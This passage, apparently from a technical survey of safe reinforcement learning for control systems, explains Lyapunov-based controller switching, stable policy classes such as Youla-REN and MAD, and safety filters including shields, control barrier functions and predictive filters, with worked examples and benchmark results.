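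In the first test trial, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds outside the zone in Experiment 5 and 922 seconds in Experiment 6. In the last 100 test trials, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference of borderline statistical significance, so prior knowledge apparently did not worsen final performance.

The formal guarantee is of little use in this problem. The disturbances alone eventually carry the pendulum into the upright zone under any controller, so with either agent the pendulum is certain to return there infinitely often. Yet the pendulum spent no time in the zone in the worst test trials of Experiment 6, while in Experiment 5 it spent more than a third of the worst trial there.

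### An arm, and controllers that check their own descent

The last problem is a simulated arm with three joints that must reach a horizontal, fully extended position and stop there. The cost grows with the joints' distance from that position and with any torque beyond what is needed to hold the arm there. Perkins and Barto found it virtually impossible to reach the goal by switching among constant torques, so all of their controllers use feedback linearization. The motors cancel gravity and the forces produced by the arm's own motion, leaving a simple linear system for which a regulator is easy to design. This wastes effort because the arm's natural dynamics could often have helped, so the agent has something to gain by learning.

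There are five basic controllers. A1 moves the arm to the goal at a moderate speed, A2 moves it faster, and A3 moves it more gently. A4 and A5 fold in the outer links so that the arm can swing about its first joint with less torque, but they do not aim for the goal. The regulator design behind A1 also gives a quadratic Lyapunov function L, which A1 lowers from every state outside the goal set. The other four controllers sometimes raise L.

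To make them usable, Perkins and Barto define a descending version of any controller C:

- Apply C if L is at least 0.1 and C would make L fall at a rate of at least 0.1 per second.
- Otherwise apply A1.

The descending version tests both conditions continuously, so control can pass from C to A1 in the middle of the agent's one-second step. As a result, L always falls at a rate of at least 0.1 or at the rate A1 achieves, which has a positive minimum outside the goal set, so every step ends in the goal set or lowers L by at least a fixed amount, as Theorem 1 requires. The descending version of A4 can fold the arm as long as folding lowers L, but it cannot leave the arm folded.

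The agent's five actions, A1 and the descending versions of the other four, are fixed before learning starts, and nothing checks the agent's choice among them. Within each descending version, however, the online test works like a safety filter, with A1 as the backup policy. Data never change the test's outcome, so in a given state C either always passes or always fails. The 2000 design that required constant descent already had a simpler version of this filter. If the chosen control law was about to break the descent condition in mid-step, the other one took over for the rest of the step.

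Later algorithms apply a similar rule to a learned function. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) uses the critic, the agent's estimate of future cost. At each step, the algorithm looks for an update of the critic that puts its value a fixed amount below the value at the last successful update. If it finds none, a stabilizing policy chooses the action. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) lets a learned policy act while the critic's estimate keeps improving on a running benchmark. Otherwise, a fallback policy usually takes over, but the algorithm sometimes randomly lets the learned policy continue. Both restrictions are dynamic, because whether the learned policy may act in a given state depends on what has happened before.

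### What the arm experiments found

The agents in Experiments 7 and 9 used A1 and the four descending versions. Those in Experiments 8 and 10 used the five basic controllers. Experiments 9 and 10 added random disturbances to the joint positions. Each experiment had 25 runs, with 1,000 rounds of learning and test trials from nine starting poses. The round averages below cover all nine poses.

| | Experiment 7 | Experiment 8 | Experiment 9 | Experiment 10 |
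|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controllers** | Descending | Basic | Descending | Basic |
| **Random disturbances** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Average test cost, first 10 rounds** | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| **Average test cost, last 100 rounds** | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| **Average learning cost, last 100 rounds** | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| **Highest cost of a single test trial** | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |
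| **Longest test trial** | 10.9 s | Timed out | 12.4 s | Timed out |

A1 alone has a cost of 434 without disturbances and 448 with them. The agents restricted to descent started close to this level and ended about a quarter below it, so the restriction left them considerable room to improve. In the final tests, their cost was still 13 per cent higher than that of the unrestricted agents without disturbances, and 6 per cent higher with them. As with the pendulum, the restricted agents did better than the unrestricted ones while exploration continued.

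The worst cases differ far more than the averages. The unrestricted agents' worst test trial had about a hundred times the cost of the restricted agents' worst. A few disastrous trials dominate the early average of 2,219 in Experiment 8, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is ±1,900. Without exploration, the unrestricted agents had no guarantee of ever choosing a controller that lowers L. Even in learning trials, A1 was the only one of the five controllers certain to lower L, so q in Theorem 2 is 0.02, not the 0.1 that Perkins and Barto state.

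### One function for 81 controllers

Experiments 8 and 10 do not show what happens when every controller is stable by itself but no shared function covers them all, because A4 and A5 never aim for the goal. A recent study of a simulated quadcopter comes closer. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, let a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, choose among 81 linear controllers ten times a second. Under controller i, the tracking errors z follow a linear system with matrix Aᵢ, apart from a disturbance caused by the moving reference path. All 81 controllers satisfy

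AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q

with the same positive definite matrices P and Q. The sign ⪯ means that the difference between the two sides is never positive as a quadratic form. Without the disturbance, V(z) = zᵀPz therefore falls at a rate of at least zᵀQz, whichever controller is active. With it, V can rise near the goal, but a suitably chosen sublevel set remains invariant under any order of switching. The guarantee is therefore that the errors stay within set limits.

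Choosing among the 81 controllers reduced the average hover error by 17.9 per cent compared with one fixed controller, from 13.3 to 10.9 mm. Tsai and colleagues then trained a second agent on 81 other controllers. Each was stable, but the same optimisation program could not find a single P suitable for all of them. Under ideal conditions this agent was also safe in every run. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, it was safe in only 2 per cent of runs, while the first agent, whose controllers shared a Lyapunov function, remained safe in all of them.

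That comparison suggests that the second set failed because it lacked a shared function, but does not prove it. The theorem does not cover delays, and no agent was safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The second set also included faster controllers, which tend to tolerate delay poorly, and this may explain the failures instead. However, it is an established result in the general theory of switched systems that switching among individually stable controllers can destabilise a system.

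### What the designer has to supply

Perkins and Barto acknowledge that the main difficulty is finding the Lyapunov function. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still describes this as "hard work, demanding skill and experience". In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) had a language model propose the terms of a candidate function and used convex optimisation to fit the coefficients. The method found functions that passed a combination of formal and numerical checks for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature and 326 of 600 synthetic systems. The best older tool succeeded on 68 of the 109. However, these systems have no control input. A switching agent needs one function that decreases under each of several controllers, which is harder to find. Tsai and colleagues note that requiring a single quadratic function may exclude safe controllers.

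The method also suits only some tasks, mainly bringing a system to a target, keeping it there, or making it follow a path. And the restriction can exclude better policies, as it did for both the pendulum and the arm.

In all of these experiments the designers knew the dynamics. Perkins and Barto concede that an agent can then learn in simulation, where safety during learning is not an issue. Their method would matter more for a machine whose dynamics are partly unknown, but the designer then lacks the explicit Lyapunov function that the method needs. They suggest using a robust control Lyapunov function instead, which works for a whole class of possible systems. In the earlier example, x² was such a function for a system whose growth factor was known only to lie between 1.1 and 1.3. An agent could switch among several controllers that lower x² for every factor in that range, and learn on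 the real machine which choices suit the machine's actual growth factor. Perkins and Barto conjecture that essentially the same design would be safe in such cases, but they left this for future work.

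## Policy classes in which every member is stable

The switching designs let the agent choose among a few hand-made controllers. An engineer can instead define a continuous family of policies, with thousands of adjustable parameters, in which every parameter setting gives a stable closed loop (the system together with its controller). The learning algorithm can then change the parameters freely, with no need to check its updates or actions. The restriction is still fixed in advance, but for some kinds of system the family contains every stabilizing policy, so it excludes only unstable policies.

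Control engineers have such a family for linear systems, the Youla parameterization, which Dante Youla and two colleagues published in 1976. Vladimír Kučera obtained an equivalent result at about the same time. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2011 paper by Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake with first proposing the Youla parameterization for reinforcement learning.

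### Feeding back only the prediction error

Take the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), now with no limit on u and with an unpredictable disturbance w(t) added at each step. The controller u = −0.7x stabilizes it. If a learner adds a correction v(t) to this base controller, the state obeys

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t) + w(t).

If the correction is proportional to the state, v = kx, each step multiplies the state by 0.5 + k, so the system is stable only for k between −1.5 and 0.5. A learner that adjusts k by trial and error can easily cross these limits.

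In the Youla parameterization, the correction depends on the prediction error instead. The controller predicts each state from its model and subtracts the prediction from the state it measures:

e(t) = x(t) − [1.2x(t−1) + u(t−1)] = w(t−1).

The last action affects the real state and the prediction equally, so it cancels out of the error, which equals the last disturbance. The initial state counts as the first error, so e(0) = x(0). With v = ke, the correction therefore never influences its own later values, and no choice of k can destabilise the system. Setting k = 10 gives very poor control, but the system is still stable. Without disturbances, a state that starts at 1 goes to 10.5 and then halves at every step.

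The correction may also draw on older errors:

v(t) = q₀e(t) + q₁e(t−1) + q₂e(t−2) + …

The Youla parameter, Q, is the rule that turns errors into corrections. Q must itself be stable, which here means that its weights decay fast enough that bounded errors produce bounded corrections.

### Why no stabilizing controller is missing

The controller u = −x multiplies the state by 0.2 at each step and differs from the base controller by a correction of −0.3x. The state is then e(t) + 0.2e(t−1) + 0.04e(t−2) + …, so the weights in Q are −0.3, −0.06, −0.012 and so on. Q is stable because these weights shrink towards zero by a constant factor. If u = 0 instead, the state grows by 20 per cent a step, and the weights are 0.7, 0.84, 1.008 and so on, growing without limit. In general, a linear controller stabilizes a linear system exactly when its Q is stable. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear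 Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) extends this result to nonlinear controllers.

The state is a linear function of the weights, so a quadratic cost is convex in them and every local minimum is global. Zheng and Tang (2026, *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*) study direct search over a controller's own coefficients, for linear systems whose controller receives only noisy measurements and needs an internal memory. They prove that every local minimum is also global in this setting if the controller has as many internal variables as the system has states, even though the cost is not convex and the stabilizing controllers can form two disconnected regions. A direct search may stall at a saddle point, but a suitable perturbation can often free it. These results make convexity less of an advantage, but a direct search still lacks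 protection against an update that lands outside the stable region.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the true growth factor is 1.3 but the controller predicts with 1.2. The prediction error becomes

e(t) = 0.1x(t−1) + w(t−1).

Each correction now affects later corrections through the state. With v = ke and no disturbances, the state follows x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + 0.1k·x(t−1), which is stable only for k between −10 and 4. At k = 10, which did not cause instability when the model was exact, the state eventually grows by about 34 per cent a step.

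The small-gain theorem can restore the guarantee. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, and a loop of two stable systems stays stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. In the example, the gain from the correction to the prediction error is 0.25, so any Q with a gain below 4 is safe. If the learner feeds back the state itself, the relevant gain is from the correction to the state, which is 2.5, so the learner's gain must be below 0.4.

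*Youla-REN* (2021) reports a similar ratio for a neural network controller under model uncertainty. The permitted gain was about 6 when the network took the state as input and ten times that when it took the prediction error. Two of the networks that took the state as input had no stability guarantee. These had almost double the peak test cost and needed about twice as many training rounds to beat a robust linear policy.

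### Youla-REN

A neural network can replace the list of weights if it is guaranteed to be stable. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has internal memory and is stable for every value of its parameters, so ordinary gradient methods can train it. Barbara and colleagues use a REN as the Youla parameter for nonlinear systems that the controller may observe only through noisy measurements. An observer combines a model with the measurements to estimate the state and predict the next measurement, and the REN converts the prediction errors into corrections.

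They aim for a strong form of stability called contraction. Under the same inputs, trajectories from any two starting states a and b must approach each other exponentially:

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ βαᵗ |x_a(0) − x_b(0)|, with α below 1.

This property is global because it holds however far apart the starting points are. The closed loop should also be Lipschitz, so that its response changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its inputs. The base controller must already provide both properties. The observer must also have them, and must reproduce the system exactly when there are no disturbances.

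For linear systems, and for nonlinear systems whose full state the controller measures exactly, the class then contains all the policies that make the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz, and no others. The theorem fails when nonlinear dynamics, incomplete measurements and disturbances occur together. The paper's counterexample is essentially x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), with an observer that ignores the measurements. Because of the absolute value, the action no longer cancels out of the prediction error. Under a constant disturbance of 2 and a strong correction, two runs from different starts never converge to each other. There is still a weaker guarantee that trajectories settle into a tube around the undisturbed trajectory, with a width proportional to the disturbance.

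Three simulated experiments test the class. In one, the cost function penalizes only control effort, so the policy that minimizes it does nothing, which leaves the system unstable. The Youla-REN policy reduces the cost while keeping the system stable.

Another experiment uses a classic linear problem whose best controllers lie close to unstable ones. Barbara and colleagues trained on 100-second runs and compared Youla-REN with policies that had the same base controller and type of network but took raw measurements as input. Over ten random seeds, Youla-REN converged to nearly the optimal cost, and the other policies never came close to it. Some of them appeared stable during the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer ones.

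The last experiment adds model error. The controller balances a 10-metre pole on a cart without knowing the pole's mass, which lies between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. With a gain limit from the small-gain theorem, Youla-REN was stable over the whole range and came close to the cost of a fixed controller designed for the true mass. An LSTM (a common network with memory) added to the base controller had no stability guarantee and became unstable with light poles. A Youla policy with a linear Q was stable but levelled off at a much higher cost.

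*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) applies the same structure to a quadrotor. In simulated flights along 30 paths, with the quadrotor 30 per cent heavier than the model assumed, the controller had an average position error of 0.62 m and never crashed. The same controller without the network had an error of 0.89 m and crashed in 7 per cent of flights. The network also reduced the error on the real drone in strong wind.

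Under an external force of 15 N, about twice the drone's weight, the drone crashed in 3 per cent of simulated flights with the network and 7 per cent without it. The stability proof does not rule out such crashes, because it assumes a base controller that makes the drone's motion contracting, and limited rotor thrust can invalidate that assumption. Pries and Ryll also acknowledge that the network's gain must be bounded when the model has errors.

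### MAD: separating size from direction

A network that receives only prediction errors may struggle to learn something as simple as u = Kx. The state is the accumulated effect of all past disturbances and actions, and the network has to reconstruct it. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, therefore split each action into a magnitude and a direction:

u(t) = |M(e(0), …, e(t)) + a(t, x(0))| · D(x(0), …, x(t)), with |D| ≤ 1.

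Here M is a stable system acting on the prediction errors, and a is a signal that depends on the initial state and decays to zero. D can be any neural network that takes the state directly as input and has bounded output.

The theorem assumes that the system is already stable, either by itself or with a base controller. Stability here means that if the disturbances and actions have a finite total size (the sum of their p-th powers), so does the state trajectory. The proof is short. Since |D| is at most 1, an action is never larger than its magnitude term. That term has a finite total size whenever the disturbances do, so the actions and states do too. This holds whatever direction D points in. The guarantee is global because the initial state counts as a disturbance and can take any value. But it is weaker than contraction because it does not require trajectories from different initial states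 to approach each other.

If M ranges over all stable systems and the model is exact, the MAD policies are exactly the stabilizing policies. If the model is inexact, M must have a gain below

1 / [γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1)],

where γ(Δ) is the gain of the model error and γ(F) that of the stabilized system. In the example with a true factor of 1.3, these are 0.1 and 2.5, so the limit is about 2.9. It is stricter than the earlier limit of 4 because it also allows for model errors that depend on the action.

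Without a model, the policy must drop M and becomes |a(t, x(0))| · D. This remains stable if the unknown system is stable, but the learned part decays on a schedule. If a starts at 1 and shrinks by 20 per cent a step, the learned action is at most 0.012 after 20 steps, so the base controller handles any later disturbance almost alone.

Furieri and colleagues tested MAD on two simulated vehicles that must cross paths in a narrow corridor. Their base controller brings both vehicles to their goals but does not prevent collisions. MAD policies with about 1,900 parameters, trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, performed about as well as an ordinary neural network without a stability guarantee, both from familiar starting positions and after the vehicles exchanged starting areas. The version of MAD without a model did too. A version whose direction did not depend directly on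 the state did worse after the exchange.

### Starting from a controller that works only locally

Youla-REN and MAD need a system that is stable from every starting state, or a base controller that makes it so. For many robots, engineers have only a linear controller designed for the neighbourhood of one equilibrium. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) shows that such a controller is enough for a local guarantee. The theorem covers systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and f and g are known and smooth. A policy is locally exponentially stabilizing if every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges to it exponentially.

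The policy keeps an internal estimate x̂ of the state and applies

u = Kx̂ + (the output of a learned internal system driven by x − x̂),

where K stabilizes the linear approximation at the equilibrium. The estimate's equation contains the same action term as the real system, so the action cancels and the error x − x̂ dies out by itself. The learned system, which is locally stable by construction, then settles, and the linear feedback brings the state to the equilibrium. Furieri proves this with a weighted sum of three Lyapunov functions, one for each part. Conversely, every smooth state-feedback controller that stabilizes the equilibrium in this sense can take this form, even if it has internal memory.

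The theorem guarantees that a region of attraction exists but, as Furieri points out, does not determine its size. For example, the system ẋ = x + u with the controller u = −2x + cx³ has the closed loop ẋ = −x + cx³, which converges to the origin only from |x| < 1/√c. The region is |x| < 1 for c = 1 but only |x| < 0.01 for c = 10,000. All these controllers belong to the class, so training could shrink the region of attraction to almost nothing without leaving the class.

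In the experiment, a simulated cart carried an upright pendulum past two obstacles. Furieri compared the new class, including a direction term from MAD, against two ordinary networks added to the same linear controller. Each policy had about 7,300 parameters and was trained five times. The new class reached a lower training cost in fewer episodes. The LSTM ended at a comparable cost but without the stability guarantee, and the simpler network failed in one run because the system became unstable. All starts were close to a single point, about two units from the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about the region of attraction.

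### Is anything lost?

In principle, a complete class restricts the policy less than the descent condition does. A Lyapunov function can rise for a while, so detours and a brief push against a pendulum's motion are still possible. But completeness requires allowing every stable choice of Q or M, and a computer can search only a finite-dimensional part of that set. Furieri and colleagues note that no known type of network can approximate every system that is stable in their sense while representing only such systems. RENs can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system, but a given REN has a limited size, and training may not find its best parameters. The poor results with a linear Q, and with a MAD policy whose direction did not depend on the state, show that the choice of network can matter a lot.

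In these experiments, built-in stability usually made learning easier, probably because no update could produce a diverging run. But the comparisons are small and use fairly basic training methods. Barbara and colleagues concede that longer training and more tuning might also produce stable policies from ordinary networks. Those policies would still need a separate proof of stability.

### Stable policies can still hit obstacles

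The state of a stable system may travel a long way before it converges. The correction with k = 10 took the state from 1 to 10.5, which would wreck a machine whose state must stay below 2.4. In the corridor and cart experiments, collisions only add to the cost function. The policies learn to avoid the obstacles, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

Limits on the action can destroy stability. With the earlier limit of 0.5 on |u|, the base controller alone recovers from x = 2. But the correction with k = 10 produces a large positive action there, and even when the action is limited to 0.5, the state moves to 2.9 and cannot recover. The invariance proof of Tsai and colleagues for their 81 quadcopter controllers also assumes that the motors never reach their limits.

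One solution is to limit the learned correction in advance. For systems modelled by a recurrent neural network, Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, compute an invariant set inside which the limits on actions and outputs hold for every correction within a chosen range. A wider range generally improves performance but can make the set too small to be useful. In the example, if the total action must stay within 0.5 without clipping and there are no disturbances, corrections of up to 0.1 leave an invariant set of |x| ≤ 0.57, and corrections of up to 0.2 leave |x| ≤ 0.43. If corrections can exceed about 0.21, no such set exists. A projection layer at the network's output can also build limits into a policy.

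*Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Saccani, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead places a safety filter after the learned controller. At each step, the filter plans a short trajectory that respects all limits, ends in a known safe set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposes. It then applies that first action. Normally, each plan must also have a lower Lyapunov value than the last. A fixed rate of decrease would rule out some detours around obstacles, so the filter relaxes this requirement when the proposed action is large, and the value can even rise temporarily. Because the learned controller belongs to a stable class, its proposals shrink to zero and the strict decrease returns.

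Saccani and colleagues prove that if the filter finds a plan at the first step, it finds one at every later step, the limits always hold, and the state converges. The proof assumes an exact model and no disturbances. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, so this design loses the advantage of needing no online check.

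## Checking each action against a verified safe set

A filter like the one Saccani and colleagues place after a stable policy can also work with a learner that has no built-in stability. The learner may then propose any action, and safety depends entirely on the check at each step. Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked such checks alongside their survey. They computed one safe set per machine in advance and compared three ways of enforcing it.

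### Why a safe start stays safe

The check is a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the software can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A(s) is the set of actions for which φ(s, a) = 1. An action belongs to A(s) only if every state it could lead to lies within the safety limits and has at least one verified action.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the system starts in a state with a verified action, executing that action takes it to a state that is within the limits and also has a verified action. The same argument applies at every later step, so the filter always has a safe action available.

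The requirement that the next state have a verified action is essential. For example, if the limit on |x| is 2.6 in the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −0.5 and 0.5, the action −0.1 takes x from 2.2 to 2.54, which is within the limit. But no action can lower x from there, and x exceeds 2.6 six steps later even if u is −0.5 at every step.

φ may reject actions that are in fact safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious φ leaves only trivial behaviour, such as a car that stands at the roadside forever.

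### Three ways to handle an unsafe proposal

Action replacement executes the learner's action a if φ(s, a) = 1. Otherwise, it executes a safe action ψ(s), which need not resemble a and can be drawn at random from A(s) or chosen by a backup policy.

Action projection sends the safe action closest to the proposal:

a′ = the member of A(s) that minimises the distance to a.

Action masking lets the agent choose only from A(s). With a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole range of commands into the safe range. If all commands run from L to H and the safe ones from p to q,

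a′ = p + (a − L)(q − p)/(H − L).

Under the earlier limit of 2.4 on |x|, the safe commands at x = 2.2 run from −0.5 to −0.24. Suppose the learner proposes +0.3, which would take the state to 2.94.

| | Command sent | Next state | Safe commands at the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replacement by the backup policy** | −0.5 | 2.14 | −0.5 to −0.17 |
| **Replacement by a random safe action** | −0.5 to −0.24 | 2.14 to 2.40 | From the range above to the range below |
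| **Projection** | −0.24 | 2.40 | −0.5 to −0.48 |
| **Masking** | −0.29 | 2.35 | −0.5 to −0.42 |

(Krasowski and colleagues assume that the full and safe ranges have the same centre. That is not so here, but the formula still gives a safe command.)

Projection changes the proposed action least, but it takes the state to the edge of the safe set, where the learner has almost no safe actions left to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments. They also found that small numerical errors near the edge left the projection problem without a solution, so they recommend keeping a backup policy.

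The methods also explore differently. If the learner's proposals at x = 2.2 are uniformly random, 74 per cent of them are unsafe. Projection changes all the unsafe proposals to −0.24, and the backup policy changes them to −0.5. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. Masking also changes safe proposals, for example from −0.3 to −0.45.

### Shields from temporal logic

The filter still needs a safe set. For systems with finitely many states, engineers can derive one from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Software translates the rule into an automaton, whose states record the history needed to check the rule, such as how long the valve has been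 open. It then combines the automaton with a coarse model of the environment.

The result is a game in which, at each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows and the system answers with an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. To find the states from which it can always win, the software discards the unsafe states, then repeatedly discards every state from which the environment can force the game into a discarded one, until there are no more to discard. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that keep the game inside it.

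Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff to illustrate the need to plan ahead. Suppose the driver can change the speed by at most one cell per step, and the car then moves that many cells. At speed 3, a car that brakes as hard as possible travels another 2 + 1 = 3 cells before it stops. Holding speed 3 for one more step is therefore safe only if at least six cells remain, and accelerating to 4 is safe only if at least ten remain.

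Their shield can either list the safe actions before the agent chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterward. In the second case, the agent may rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The model can be much simpler than the real environment, but it must allow for everything the environment might do. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which limits the method to small problems.

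### Control barrier functions

For continuous systems, a control barrier function h describes the safe set as the states where h(s) ≥ 0. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require each action to satisfy

h(s(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η)h(s(t)), with η between 0 and 1.

If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. In the example, h(x) = 2.4 − x represents the upper limit. At x = 2.2, h is 0.2. With η = 1, the next state may be at most 2.4, so u must be at most −0.24, as before. With η = 0.5, h may lose at most half its value, so the next state may be at most 2.3 and u at most −0.34. With η = 0, the state may not move closer to the limit. A smaller η makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

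The filter then adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. When the barrier is linear in this way and the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding this correction means solving a quadratic program, which a computer can do quickly at each step.

Cheng and colleagues update their model by estimating its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. They require the condition to hold for the worst error within a chosen confidence level. If the prediction in the example could be off by 0.1, the limit of −0.24 at x = 2.2 would become −0.34. If more data reduced the possible error to 0.02, the limit would be −0.26. Their algorithm kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated car safe throughout learning, and learned from less data than the algorithms they compared it with.

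Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. The quadratic program then permits a violation but penalizes it heavily, which makes the violation as small as possible. The guarantee now covers only a somewhat larger set, and only if the required violation does not grow within that set. In the example it does grow. At x = 2.4 with an error of 0.1, even the strongest push may leave the state at 2.48, and from there at 2.58. Kushwaha and Biron list such infeasibility among the open problems of barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which the corrections stop the machine from making progress. Finding a barrier function is also difficult, especially when obstacles move.

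Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid the need for a verified set. From recorded data, they train a network to predict how the action changes a safety signal, such as a temperature, over one step:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)·a.

If at most one limit is active at a time, a short formula gives the nearest action that is safe under the model. Their simulated agents never violated a limit during training. But the method is meant for systems that have some slack before the limit and where a correction over one or a few steps is enough. On the unstable example, training with random actions centred on zero would give g = 1, because the model has no term for the system's own growth. At x = 2.2, the method would change the proposed action from +0.3 to +0.2. The predicted next state would be 2.4, but the actual one would be 2.84.

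### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive safety filter, the kind that Saccani and colleagues use, requires only a small safe set in advance. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced it as a way to run any reinforcement-learning algorithm on a system with limits. Each plan the filter makes must end in that small set, called the terminal set M, and a known controller keeps the system there. If the filter finds no new plan at any step, it follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the controller for M. With an exact model, one successful plan is therefore enough to keep the system safe from then on.

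A region of attraction can supply the terminal set. By the Lyapunov theorem, any suitable sublevel set of the Lyapunov function is invariant under the corresponding controller. The chosen set must also lie within the limits. The whole region of attraction may not meet this condition, because a trajectory that starts in it can break a limit on its way to the goal.

In the example, u = −0.7x halves the state wherever |x| is at most 0.7, so those states can serve as M. With a ten-step plan, the filter can start from any |x| up to about 2.21. At x = 2.2 it accepts only commands below about −0.49, because a weaker push would require more than ten steps. With a 20-step plan it accepts every command from −0.5 to −0.24, as the full safe set does. A larger terminal set would allow the same commands with a shorter plan and less computation.

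Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani proposed in 2019, simulates the learner's action followed by a backup policy instead of searching for a plan. If the simulated system reaches a known invariant set without breaking a limit, the machine executes the learner's action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy. Which actions the shield accepts depends on the backup policy's region of attraction. For example, at x = 0.8, the proposal +0.1 leads to 1.06. A backup controller clipped at 0.5 can recover from there, but one clipped at 0.2 cannot, so the shield rejects the proposal if it uses the second controller. Simulated backup runs can also define a barrier function.

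All these checks rely on the model, and in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from it can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the state back to where the filter works. This cannot overcome physical limits. If a disturbance moves the state in the example to 2.45, a full push can still bring it back below 2.4, but even a full push is not enough from 2.55.

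### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two commands. For each system, they computed a control-invariant set that allows for bounded disturbances, and all three methods used that set. A proposed action passed if every state it could lead to at the next step lay inside the set.

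The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. TD3, SAC and one version of PPO output continuous commands, while DQN and a second version of PPO choose from a list of actions. The replacement method substituted a random safe action for each unsafe one.

None of the three methods allowed a violation. Without a filter, agents with continuous commands had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent in the final quadrotor tests, and their average rewards were between −0.86 and −0.90 (values nearer zero are better). But the unfiltered discrete PPO agent had no violations in those tests and a reward of −0.11, so a filter may matter more during training than for the finished policy.

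The table shows the final quadrotor results for replacement and projection when agents learned from the actions they proposed, without a penalty. An intervention is a step where the filter changed the action.

| | Reward, replacement | Reward, projection | Interventions, replacement | Interventions, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO, continuous** | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| **PPO, discrete** | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |
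| **TD3** | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| **SAC** | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |
| **DQN** | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0% | 12% |

Replacement did better on average and with four of the five algorithms. Masking had the best result with TD3 (−0.16) but the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43) and DQN (−0.15). On the pendulum, most combinations ended with similar rewards, so the ranking depends mainly on the quadrotor.

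The difference in interventions is probably due in part to how each method handles unsafe proposals. Under random replacement, an unsafe proposal gets the reward of an average safe action, so an agent that has learned a better safe action gets more reward by proposing it. Under projection, proposing an unsafe action has the same effect as proposing the nearest safe one (action aliasing), so the agent lacks that incentive if the nearest safe action is already a good one.

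Replacing unsafe actions with the backup policy's actions instead of random ones improved continuous PPO to −0.27, but the other four algorithms did worse. Krasowski and colleagues still recommend combining a backup policy with a penalty, which is simple and was among the best performers. A backup policy needs only one safe action per state, whereas random replacement and masking need the whole safe set.

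### What the agent learns from a changed action

When projection turns +0.3 into −0.24, the learning algorithm can store the step in four ways:

- *Naive:* the proposal, +0.3, with the reward that followed.
- *Adaption penalty:* the proposal, with a penalty subtracted from the reward.
- *Safe action:* the executed command, −0.24, with the reward that followed.
- *Both:* one record with the penalised proposal and another with the executed command.

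The benchmark results support the earlier advice that on-policy algorithms should learn from the actions they propose. When discrete PPO, an on-policy algorithm, learned from the replacement actions instead, its quadrotor reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42 and interventions rose from 2 to 82 per cent of steps. The same change barely affected the reward of TD3, an off-policy algorithm (−0.19 to −0.18).

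The penalty gave the best results overall. Averaged over the five algorithms, it improved the reward from −0.24 to −0.21 under projection and from −0.18 to −0.16 under replacement. It also reduced interventions under projection from 37 to 24 per cent of steps, but nearly all of the drop came from the two algorithms that choose from a list of actions. For discrete PPO, the rate fell from 46 to 2 per cent. For SAC it fell only from 52 to 49 per cent, and for TD3 it stayed at 26.

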